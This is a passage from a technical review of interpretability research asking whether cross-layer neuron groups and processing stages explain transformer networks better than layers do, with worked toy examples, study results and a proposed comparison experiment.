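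Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the deeper model seems to spread similar stages over more layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found the same pattern in small transformers of different depths. According to *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), the share of layers that do more than refine earlier results stays about the same as models grow. This share is also no higher on harder tasks, and it is not significantly higher in models trained for long chains of reasoning.

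Later layers are still needed for some tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that the effect of removing layers depends heavily on the task, the model and the scoring method. Early layers matter most for retrieval and for assigning probabilities to given text, but middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text. A layer can look unimportant when a test scores one token at a time, perhaps because small errors only add up over a long answer.

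Researchers don't agree on a single list of stages either. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes three, in which a model turns text into abstract concepts, reasons with them and turns the result back into text. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) finds four for mathematics problems, from stripping away the story to doing the calculation. The first of these four stages ends 26% to 28% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, but 48% of the way through Qwen-2.5-14B. These lists can all be useful, but they divide the same kind of model in ways that suit different questions.

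### Why neighbouring layers look alike

*CAST* (2025) finds three blocks in the CKA matrices of transformers and takes them as confirmation of "fundamentally different computational operations". Skip connections make this inference doubtful, because each layer adds its output to a running total. If the total has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, the cosine similarity between the total before and after is 10/√104 = 0.98, whatever the added vector represents. After ten such layers, each adding a vector perpendicular to the others, the similarity to the original total is still 10/√140 = 0.85. Layers with nothing in common can therefore form a block because each adds little to a large total.

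High similarity between layers doesn't require useful computation. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) describes three phases in trained language models, but with random embeddings the phases disappeared and similarity was still above 0.92 at every layer. Training therefore seems to create the boundaries but not the high similarity. Some boundaries also have mundane causes. In a 46-layer Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) traces a late drop in similarity mainly to a jump in the size of the running total.

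Jacobs and colleagues accept that similar activations don't guarantee similar functions, so they tested the functions directly. In DINOv2, replacing a layer with another from the same stage preserved accuracy, while using one from a different stage made the model collapse. This is good evidence that the stages differ in what their layers do, although layers in the same stage are also closer together on average, which could explain part of the result. *SHARP* (2025) reports that language models still work after a milder change, replacing a layer's MLP with a neighbouring layer's.

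Jacobs and colleagues then trained a substitute for DINOv2 that has only one layer per stage and applies it repeatedly. With two such layers, the substitute recovered 96% of DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, and with three it recovered 98%. They conclude that each stage repeats a single operation. However, the repeated layer receives its position in the network as an input, so it can act differently at each step. The same kind of substitute imitated untrained networks even better than it imitated trained ones, so part of its success comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network has learned.

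Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer*, argue that small updates alone can produce the blocks, without any repetition. They replaced each stage with a single new layer that runs once. This table compares versions of DINOv2 with six stages or six layers:

| Version | Layers run | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 12 | 84.6% | 47.3 |
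| One layer per stage, repeated | 12 | 84.0% | 44.2 |
| One layer per stage, run once | 6 | 84.2% | 42.9 |
| Pruned without using the stages | 6 | 83.5% | not given |

For classification, a single step can replace a whole stage, as a virtual layer should allow. Segmentation, which labels every part of the image, gets worse by more, so the steps inside a stage aren't merely redundant. The two substitutes work in different ways but classify about equally well, so neither result shows how the original network works inside a stage. Pruning without using the stages lowers the score by only another 0.7 points, and by only 0.1 for another model, DeiT-III, so the exact boundaries evidently don't matter much for this test.

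### Functions that run side by side

Even with perfect boundaries, stages cannot separate functions that share layers. If a1 and a2 vary independently and equally in the toy network, the CKA is 0.98 between layers a and b, 0.99 between b and c, and 0.93 between a and c, so any reasonable threshold would merge all three layers into one stage. That stage would show that the network passes its inputs along almost unchanged, but not that it does so in two nearly separate columns.

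The same happens on a larger scale in language models. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in turn, to see which layers build directly on which others. The strongest links were few and often connected distant layers. A stage boundary can split such a mechanism, and the stages on either side also contain many uninvolved layers.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that their stages are averages over many tokens. Two stages can occur in the same layer, and some kinds of token may not follow the average sequence, such as the last token of a name whose associated facts the model has to recall.

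## Putting the groups in order

Stages follow the order of their layers. Groups that cut across layers have no such fixed order, and most methods for finding them return only lists of members. For example, ULCMOD's programming module is a set of neurons from many layers, and ULCMOD doesn't show what they receive from other modules or pass on to them. Patel and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their automatic grouping of features. To explain a network, researchers also need to know each group's inputs and outputs, and which groups have to act before it.

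### The module graph

A module graph has one node for each group and an arrow from group X to group Y if any unit in X feeds a unit in Y. The graph omits links inside a group. Computer scientists call this a quotient graph and use it to schedule large computations. *A Simple and Elegant Mathematical Formulation for the Acyclic DAG Partitioning Problem* (Özkaya and Çatalyürek, 2022) also gives each arrow the total weight of the links it replaces.

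Groups can run one after another, each finishing its work in a single turn, only if the module graph has no cycle (a route along the arrows that returns to its start). Without a cycle, at least one group receives no input from the others and can run first. The remaining graph also has no cycle, so another group can run next, and so on. In a cycle, each group depends on output from another before it can finish. The network can still run because its individual units have an order, but it has to switch back and forth between the groups.

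The two columns of the toy network form a cycle, because a1 feeds b2 and a2 feeds b1. Layers never form a cycle, since every link in a feedforward network runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

Cycles are common even with only two groups. In *Symmetry-breaking symmetry in directed spectral partitioning*, Pasadakis, Steiner and colleagues (2025) used ordinary spectral clustering to split each of 40 acyclic graphs into two groups. Most of the graphs came from scientific and engineering calculations. The module graph had a cycle in 72.5% of the splits.

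Groups in transformers should be harder to put in order, because every attention part and every MLP can use the output of all the earlier ones. If even the weakest link counts, two groups form a cycle unless one ends at or before the layer where the other begins. Groups can then be ordered only if the ranges of layers they cover overlap at most at the ends, which makes them close to stages. Virtual layers that run side by side can be ordered only if some links are weak enough to ignore.

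### Ways to remove a cycle

The simplest way to remove the cycle is to merge the groups that form it. *Cutwidth Bounds via Vertex Partitions* (2025) describes the general version, which merges all nodes that can reach one another and always leaves a graph without cycles. In the toy network, merging puts both columns, and so the whole network, into one group.

Another way to remove the cycles is to split the groups by depth. The columns exchange signals between layers b and c as well as between a and b, so cutting each column after layer a is not enough, and the cuts have to continue until every unit is alone. The method of Watanabe and colleagues avoids cycles from the start because each of its communities lies within one layer.

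Pasadakis and colleagues instead move some nodes to the other group. Their algorithm lists all the nodes in an order that respects every arrow, taking nodes from the first group as early as it can, and then cuts the list in two. On average, 93.1% of the nodes stayed in their original group. That rose to 95.8% when the original split came from a modified spectral method, which minimises

Σ (x_u − x_v)² − c (Σ (x_u − x_v))²

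Each sum runs over all arrows from a node u to a node v, and x is the number the method assigns to each node. The first term penalises links between groups, as in ordinary spectral clustering. The second rewards links that cross in the same direction, because their differences add up instead of cancelling, and c sets the size of the reward. With either method, about three-quarters of the repaired splits separated the graph less cleanly than they did before repair.

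The toy network does much worse. With two equal halves, the repair puts a1, a2 and b1 in one group and b2, c1 and c2 in the other, which destroys the columns. Better algorithms can't always avoid such losses, and the best ordered division is hard to find. *Graph Partitioning with Acyclicity Constraints* (2017) proves that for three or more groups of equal size, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

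The remaining way to remove the cycle is to drop weak links and measure the error. Dropping only the links from the second column to the first (a2 to b1 and b2 to c1) breaks the cycle. The first column then runs first and gives c1 = a1. The second gives c2 = 0.2 × a1 + a2, which is very close to the correct 0.2 × a1 + 1.01 × a2.

| Repair | Resulting groups | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge the cycle | All six units together | No separate parts |
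| Cut by depth | Six groups of one unit | All 4.4 of the link weight runs between groups |
| Move units | a1, a2, b1 / b2, c1, c2 | 2.2 of the 4.4 runs between groups |
| Drop links from the second column to the first | Two columns, one after the other | c1 loses 0.01 × a1 + 0.2 × a2, and c2 loses 0.01 × a2 |
| Drop all crossing links | Two columns, side by side | c1 loses 0.01 × a1 + 0.2 × a2, and c2 loses 0.2 × a1 + 0.01 × a2 |

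Dropping links is the only option that keeps the columns, but also the only one that makes the explanation inexact. It still seems the best option for virtual layers, as long as researchers measure the error by running the network without the dropped links rather than estimating it from the links' weights.

### Keeping the cycle

Researchers can also keep the cycle. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) shows that a model with cycles can correctly describe where a process without cycles ends up after many steps. The toy columns behave similarly if they run in rounds, each using the other's values from the previous round. The values of a1 and a2 are correct after one round, b1 and b2 after two, and c1 and c2 after three. The result is exact, but the three rounds just repeat the network's layer-by-layer computation.

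*Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for working out the effects of interventions from a group-level graph with cycles. The earlier framework it extends did not allow groupings that produce cycles. The new rules allow any cycle that includes at least one group of two or more units, so they cover the toy columns. They are most useful when experiments are impossible and the links between individual variables are unknown, but in a neural network experiments are possible and the links are known. The rules also don't provide an order for the groups.

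### Modules in series and in parallel

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) avoid these problems with a stricter definition of a module. They study temporal graph networks, which keep a record for each member of a group (such as a person who might catch a disease) and update it after every event. They define a module as a set of neurons in consecutive layers that interacts with the rest of the network only through its input and output layers. Two modules can share input or output neurons.

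In the toy network, layers a and b form one module and layers b and c form another. The columns aren't modules, because b1 and b2 are in the middle of their columns but have links to the other column.

Xiong and colleagues use modules to calculate relevance, the share of an output that an explanation credits to each path through the network. A path takes one neuron from each layer. The shares of all the paths add up to 1, although some can be negative. For two modules in series, M1 and M2, the shares multiply:

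R(input, middle | output) = R_M1(input | middle) × R_M2(middle | output)

Here R(x | y) is the share of y's relevance that goes to x. For modules in parallel, the shares add. If parallel modules need the same inputs, the method inserts a duplication layer that gives each module its own copy.

Suppose a1 and a2 are both 1 in the toy network, and each unit's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Then c1 is 1.21, and b1 contributes 1.1 of that, or 0.909. a1 also contributes 0.909 of b1, so the path from a1 through b1 to c1 gets 0.909 × 0.909 = 0.826. The path through b2 gets 0.091 × 0.091 = 0.008. Added before rounding, the two paths give a1 a total of 0.835.

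Adding up the paths in this way is called marginalising the inner layer. It keeps the relevance that passes from a module's inputs to its outputs but hides the steps in between, as a virtual layer in an explanation should.

Skip connections would break the definition, so the method copies the skipped signal into every layer it bypasses. This can make the connections between modules very wide. In an LSTM, for example, each time step becomes a module in series with the next. Each module has to pass on its own state and copies of all the inputs that later steps will need.

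The temporal graph network has three modules in series, which process events, refine the records and make the prediction. Xiong and colleagues tested their method on a simulated epidemic among 500 people. In one example, the 20 events it ranked as most relevant included the entire most likely chain of infection. The other methods, including a version of theirs that ignored the event-processing module, found at best the last few steps of that chain.

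However, these modules come from the network's design. The definition does not help find modules that formed during training, and most of the groups in earlier sections would not meet it because they exchange signals with other groups throughout.

### Causal abstraction

Even a group with clear inputs and outputs may not do what its label describes. Causal abstraction tests whether it does by comparing the network with a simple algorithm the network is thought to follow. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives an early definition, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops it into a theory for interpretability.

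A researcher assigns a separate group of units to each variable in the algorithm and puts any unused units in a leftover group. The researcher also chooses a rule that translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention that the assignment covers,

translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

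So changing a group of units must have the same consequences as changing its variable.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a small handmade network. It receives two pairs of symbols and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain equal symbols or both contain different ones. The algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair is equal, another for whether the second pair is equal, and a third for whether these two answers agree. The network has two hidden layers of four units. In the first, two units measure the difference p within the first pair, and the other two measure the difference q within the second. The output is

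max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

which is 0 if the pairs are alike.

If all four symbols are 0, then p, q and the output are all 0. To test the variable for the second pair, we run the network on another input in which only that pair differs, and copy the values of that pair's two units into the original run. Now q is 1 and the output is 0.01, so the network's answer is that the pairs are not alike. Changing the variable in the algorithm gives the same answer. This kind of copying is called an interchange intervention, and the share of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

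The units in the second hidden layer don't correspond to any variable. They still run, but their computation counts as part of the algorithm's final comparison. So a step can span several layers, even though its variable corresponds only to the units that hold the result.

The same test can show whether a weak link matters. Suppose the toy network's inputs are always 0 or 1, outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and all others as 0, and the algorithm copies a1 to b1 to c1 and a2 to b2 to c2. Copying b1 or b2 from one run into another then always gives the output that the algorithm predicts, because the leak from the other column is at most 0.21. The crossing links never change an answer at this level of detail, so the algorithm can leave them out and has no cycle. This works only in a shallow network, because with five sets of links instead of two, the leak reaches 0.51 and the algorithm starts to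 give wrong answers.

The definition also allows a variable's group to include units from several layers. An intervention then fixes all of them at once, which overrides signals from the group's earlier units to its later ones. It therefore tests how the group affects the rest of the network, but not how the group works internally. *Causal Abstraction* notes that merging variables in this way generally creates cycles, even if the original model had none.

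Trained networks rarely have such tidy units. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier work on the same task that found no suitable groups of units in a trained network, but did find the algorithm after rotating a hidden layer's activations. The standard way to find such a rotation is distributed alignment search. *PLOT* (2026) points out that this method works at one chosen site, such as a layer, so finding the right site is a separate problem. A variable spread over several layers would be even harder to find.

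### Passing the test for the wrong reason

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so a high score doesn't directly confirm the algorithm's inner variables or the order of its steps.

If the translation can be any reversible function, the test becomes almost meaningless. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a proof that, under mild conditions, every network that solves a task would then count as implementing every algorithm for that task.

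Restricting the translation to rotations or other linear maps helps, but isn't enough. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing links, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A search can choose a direction halfway between the two. Copying the value along this direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also shifts the activations along the verb direction, and can change "is" to "are". The test would wrongly suggest that the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

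Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. An explanation that fails the intervention test is wrong as stated, but one that passes needs further evidence that the network normally uses the connection.

### Studying interfaces instead

Another approach is to study what passes between modules instead of what happens inside them. Two modules can work together only if the receiver responds consistently to what the sender produces, which requires something like a shared format. Researchers who understand the format can read every message that uses it, so they learn more than they would from understanding a single feature. A third module may also use an existing format, since that should be easier to learn than a new one. Changing a message should have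 fewer side effects than changing a module's inner workings, because the message exists to affect the receiver.

This argument assumes that networks have modules with reasonably clear boundaries, but large systems can work without such boundaries. One function in the database program MySQL has more than 1,500 lines, refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query that reads data. Training could produce something similar, because it rewards any useful connection, including those that cross module boundaries. The example isn't decisive, because the function is still a separate part of a larger program. But the clusters that Filan and colleagues found in pruned networks sent most of their connection weight to other clusters, so they don't appear to have narrow interfaces.

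The evidence for interfaces is better for individual attention heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) scores the connection between an earlier component and a later one by multiplying their weight matrices:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The score is high if the later component reads from the directions that the earlier one writes to. In the cases examined, attention heads in different layers communicate through only one or two directions, and changing the activations along those directions controls the signal. This worked for signals that affect a later head's queries and values, but not for signals that affect its keys.

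Wang also finds that heads communicate across many layers, but they do so through the transformer's shared running total, so a channel between two heads doesn't separate either one from the rest of the network. Researchers can therefore study these channels without first deciding how to group the heads. It is not yet known whether larger groups share a common format, as the interface argument predicts.

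## Whether groups explain more than layers do

Cross-layer groups are worth the trouble of finding and ordering only if they make a network easier to understand than its layers already do. "Easier to understand" can mean at least four things:

- Each group has one function that a person can describe.
- Removing a group has a specific effect, harming some abilities and sparing others.
- The description of a group correctly predicts behaviour that nobody used when writing the description.
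- The whole account of the network is shorter.

These criteria can disagree, even in the toy network. If both of its inputs are 1, both outputs are 1.21.

| Criterion | Three layers | Two columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One function per group | Layer b passes on both inputs | Each column copies one input |
| Specific effect | Removing layer b lowers both outputs to 0 | Removing the first column lowers c1 to 0 but c2 only to 1 |
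| Prediction | 1.21 for each output, which is correct | 1 for each output |
| Length | Eight link weights | Two copying rules |

The columns do better than the layers on everything except prediction. The column account leaves out the links that cross between columns, which makes it shorter but also makes its predictions worse.

A describable function is weak evidence on its own. For instance, ULCMOD's modules have readable labels and help a classifier sort prompts, but Yu and colleagues did not test the labels by removing modules.

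### Comparing clusters with random groups

Removal tests need a baseline, because removing almost any large group of neurons does some damage. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) provided one for spectral clusters. Filan (2024) gives the reason for the study in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*: clusters help people understand a network if they perform different subtasks, but otherwise their use is unclear.

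Hod and colleagues started from an ideal modular network, in which every subtask is necessary, only one group performs it, and that group does nothing else. Removing a group from such a network would lower accuracy, so they used the drop in accuracy to measure a group's importance. The neurons in a group would also respond to related things, which they called coherence. They tested for both as follows:

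1. Turn the network into a graph. The links are either absolute weights, as in the earlier work on clusterability, or squared correlations between the neurons' activations.
2. Use spectral clustering to group the neurons, either in the whole network at once or in one layer at a time. Whole-network clustering used 16 clusters, or 32 for the ImageNet models.
3. Cut each cluster that spans several layers into one piece per layer.
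4. Compare each piece with 19 random groups that have the same number of neurons and come from the same layer.

They measured coherence in three ways. The first was to remove a piece and check whether this hurt some classes of image much more than others, as it should if the piece serves particular classes. The other two used feature visualisation, in which an optimiser adjusts an image until it excites the piece as strongly as possible. A single image should be able to excite a coherent piece strongly, and if the piece represents a class, the network should confidently assign the image to that class.

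Each piece gets a rank p among its random counterparts, and a low p means that it is more important or coherent than most of them. Hod and colleagues combined the ranks of a network's n pieces into the Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

With 19 random groups, p can be 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. Ranks spread evenly over these values give F = 0.98. Because of the logarithm, the best ranks influence F the most. If half the pieces ranked above all their random counterparts and the other half ranked below all of theirs, F would be 1.86, although the average rank would be no better than chance. The team therefore also compared the average piece with random groups.

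The networks were an MLP and a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, a VGG network for CIFAR-10, and VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Hod and colleagues applied each measure to five of these six, with two kinds of graph and two kinds of clustering, which makes 20 tests per measure. They give results for whole networks and not the share of individual pieces that passed. Their significant results add up as follows:

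| Measure | Tests with unusually many high-ranking pieces | Tests in which the average piece clearly beat random groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance: drop in accuracy | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Coherence: one image strongly excites the piece | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Coherence: damage differs between classes | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Coherence: network confidently classifies the image | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

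Clustering therefore nearly always finds some clusters that matter much more than random groups, but the typical cluster often doesn't. With clusters based on weights across the whole network, the average score corresponds to about 50% more damage than a random group would do in VGG-16, but only about half as much in the CIFAR-10 network.

The clusters do not seem to specialise in classes. In VGG-16, removing them did more damage than removing random groups, but spread it more evenly across classes. A cluster can still be useful without specialising in this way. A group of edge detectors, for example, should help with recognising most things. The clearest specialisation was in an MLP trained to add two digits placed side by side. Almost all the clusters in its first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups did so much less.

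Some of the coherence may come from neurons that duplicate each other, which Lange and colleagues suspected in networks trained with dropout. Hod and colleagues reply that clustering by correlated activity should find duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, but did not reliably score better. It did score better in the CIFAR-10 network, where the Fisher statistics for how strongly one image excites a piece were 2.34 and 2.67 with correlations and 1.46 and 1.00 with weights. The team also trained versions of this network without dropout or an L₂ penalty, which should leave fewer duplicates. Clustering still found unusually important pieces in most tests, though the average piece was at most about 10% more important than a random group.

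Because of its third step, the study never tested a cross-layer group as a whole, which is its main limitation for this report's question. It did compare clustering the whole network with clustering each layer separately, and found no clear difference. With graphs based on weights, whole-network clustering had a higher Fisher statistic for importance in all five networks, but it had no such consistent advantage with graphs based on correlations or on the image-based measures of coherence.

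### Evidence since the 2022 survey

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of networks in *Toward Transparent AI* and judged that methods for dividing trained networks into modules had had "very limited success" in finding divisions with many distinct parts. Stephen Casper worked on the survey and on both clustering studies, so this judgement came partly from someone who had worked on such methods. The survey suggests combining these methods with training that encourages modularity. Golechha and colleagues later tried such training and got smaller circuits but, according to their revised abstract, no increase in specialisation.

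Large language models now provide better evidence of specialised groups. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

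For each task, the team wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They measured how much each MLP neuron's activation differed between the two problems. To get a score, they multiplied this difference by the gradient, which estimates how strongly the neuron affects the choice between the two answers. The 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, regardless of layer, formed the group for that task.

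They then disabled each task's group while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, by replacing the neurons' activations with those from the altered version of the problem. Setting the activations to zero or to their averages gave similar results.

| Domain of the disabled group | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
| --- | --- | --- |
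| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

This test is stricter than a comparison with random neurons, because every group matters for its own task. It also avoids the problem with Liu and colleagues' functional networks, where switching off ten of them in one model ruined performance on every test.

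The evidence for four separate modules is weaker. Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance, and tasks in the same domain tend to share vocabulary. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain the separation, because GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. But the groups for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Each domain therefore looks more like a set of loosely related groups than a single module.

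The important neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, but they were largely different neurons for each domain. Removing one of these layers would presumably harm several domains together, though Han and colleagues did not try this. Whole layers therefore seem unlikely to separate the domains as well as the groups did.

Shilov and colleagues compared a group directly with its layers, using the six neurons that favour a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six neurons changed the model's predictions more than removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same six layers, with a median divergence of 4.99 against 3.15. The probability of the model's original top prediction changed by an average of 0.42 when the six neurons were removed and 0.38 when nearly all the layers' MLP neurons were. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect.

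For this one decision, six neurons account for about as much as the entire MLPs of six layers. The effect also seems specific. The larger community containing these neurons passed the team's tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". But a six-neuron group has an advantage over a layer when the question is about one narrow behaviour, and the experiment does not show whether a full set of groups would explain the model better than its full set of layers.

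### Predictions and length

Räuker and colleagues regard an interpretation as a hypothesis, which is useful only if people can use it to make correct predictions. They also want researchers to test methods on randomly chosen cases instead of the most impressive ones. Few studies of cross-layer groups meet this standard.

The description of the "an" community predicts fairly well where its neurons matter. Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed its tests on them. Removing the neurons mattered on most of these prompts, as it should if the description is right. The exceptions included common expressions such as "to give you an", where the rest of the phrase is enough to suggest "example".

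Most of the other communities have not been tested this way. A language model classified thousands of them by function, and Shilov and colleagues warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad. Many behaviours are also harder to sample than "words after *an*", because they have no clear boundary and it is hard to say which new prompts a description should cover.

Whether groups make an explanation shorter depends on how much it has to cover. Six neurons are a very short explanation of one choice. But at the single setting with the best coverage, 5,281 communities passed the tests on at least ten prompts each, and all the communities found at that setting covered only 5.74% of prompts. A list of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers is short and covers everything, but it explains very little.

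A fair measure of length would therefore have to count mistakes and omissions. One way is to add the length of the descriptions to the length of the information needed to correct their predictions. For the toy columns, the total would include two copying rules and a correction for the crossing links. If the correction has to be very precise, the column account could be as long as the layer account.

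### Whether an explanation needs parts

Philosophers have proposed different standards for explaining a network, some of which don't require dividing it into parts. Kästner and Crook argue for mechanistic explanation, which identifies functional parts and shows how they work together. A part can be any structure that serves a function, so researchers should look for parts without assuming that they are neurons or layers.

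Kästner and Crook expect this kind of research to improve prediction and control in new situations. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this mistake, but it was easy to explain because researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. They accept that such research can take much more time and labour than standard explanation methods. Their position allows for virtual layers but does not favour them, and individual neurons were enough in the CLIP example.

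In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) doubts that researchers can always break large networks into components in this way, because each component's behaviour may depend on too many others. A topological explanation instead uses an overall property of the network or its data, such as the pattern of connections.

One of Rabiza's examples is a small network that has to separate points in the middle of a line from points at both ends. With only one hidden unit whose output always rises with its input, the points stay in the same order, so no single cut-off can separate the middle from both ends. Two hidden units are enough, because one switches on just before the middle section and the other just after it, and only the middle points activate the first unit without the second. The number of units explains why the smaller network fails, so there is no need to divide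 it into functional groups.

Rabiza also requires counterfactual dependence, meaning the outcome would have been different if the topological property had been different. Correlation alone is not enough, and many topological studies of neural networks do not meet this requirement. For instance, one team used patterns of correlation among neurons to predict test accuracy with errors of 4.6% to 8.45%, but did not show that changing the patterns would change the accuracy.

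Another team came closer by intervening on the first-layer filters of image networks. They had noticed that these filters tend to form a circle of edge detectors at different angles. When they fixed the filters to an ideal version of this circle, the network did better on a new set of images than with random filters or filters learned in the usual way.

The same requirement applies to the n-cut, which is also a property of the pattern of connections. Filan and colleagues gave neurons random tags before training. The tags lowered the n-cut sharply but barely changed accuracy, so the n-cut does not explain how accurate those networks are. It might still explain something else, such as how far the effects of damage spread.

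Pluralists think there is no single best way to divide a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* compares the situation to biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any of these levels as the only correct one. On this view, the best division may depend on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand how the network generalises or detect deception. The discovery that one task can have many different circuits fits pluralism well.

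These positions are largely compatible. Kästner and Crook also think that what counts as relevant depends on a researcher's aims, and Rabiza accepts that mechanistic and topological explanations can answer different questions. Pluralism also doesn't make every division equally good. If the question is which abilities a model will lose when certain neurons fail, some divisions will lead to more accurate answers than others, and an experiment can show which.

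### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared cross-layer groups with layers while keeping the number and size of the groups equal. Both matter, because removing a larger group usually does more damage and having more groups allows a more detailed description. Even the toy network comparison doesn't match them, since the network has three layers of two units but two columns of three.

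ULCMOD would be a convenient starting point, since it already favours modules of equal size. Dividing the neurons of the 7B model that Yu and colleagues studied into 28 modules would match its 28 layers in number and very nearly in size. The experiment would need at least three baselines:

| Baseline | What it would test |
| --- | --- |
| The MLP neurons of each of the 28 layers | Whether the modules explain more than the layers |
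| 28 random groups of the same size | Whether any division would do equally well |
| The 28 modules after swapping neurons between them within each layer | Whether it matters which neurons a module contains, or only how many it has from each layer |

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, with some kinds of task appearing only in the third. Use the first set to form the modules.
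2. Disable each group on the second set. Show the effects to a person or language model, who writes a description of fixed length without knowing which division the group belongs to.
3. Give only the descriptions to a different judge, who predicts which prompts in the third set each group will affect.
4. Disable each group on the third set and compare the results with the predictions.

The main score would be the accuracy of the predictions. Researchers could measure specificity by how much more disabling a group harms performance on the tasks in its description than on other tasks. To test whether a group has a clear function, several people could describe it independently. Repeating the experiment with shorter descriptions would show how much each division can explain in a given number of words. The n-cut would be an unfair score because it is biased against layers.

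Disabling a whole group could make the model fail at everything, as happened when Lad and colleagues deleted the first layer, and researchers then couldn't identify the group's specific effect. They could instead weaken each group just enough to cause the same average damage. They should also replace activations with values from other prompts instead of zeros, because zeros can remove a constant signal that every task needs. The experiment should use several runs of ULCMOD because different runs can produce different groups.

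A second version should use small groups. Whole layers may do badly only because nobody selected their neurons for a common function, so beating them would not show that crossing layers helps. Researchers could run a method that finds groups of up to 128 neurons, such as the one by Shilov and colleagues, once on the whole model and once within each layer. If the cross-layer groups did no better than single-layer groups of the same size, the benefit would come from choosing related neurons and not from crossing layers.
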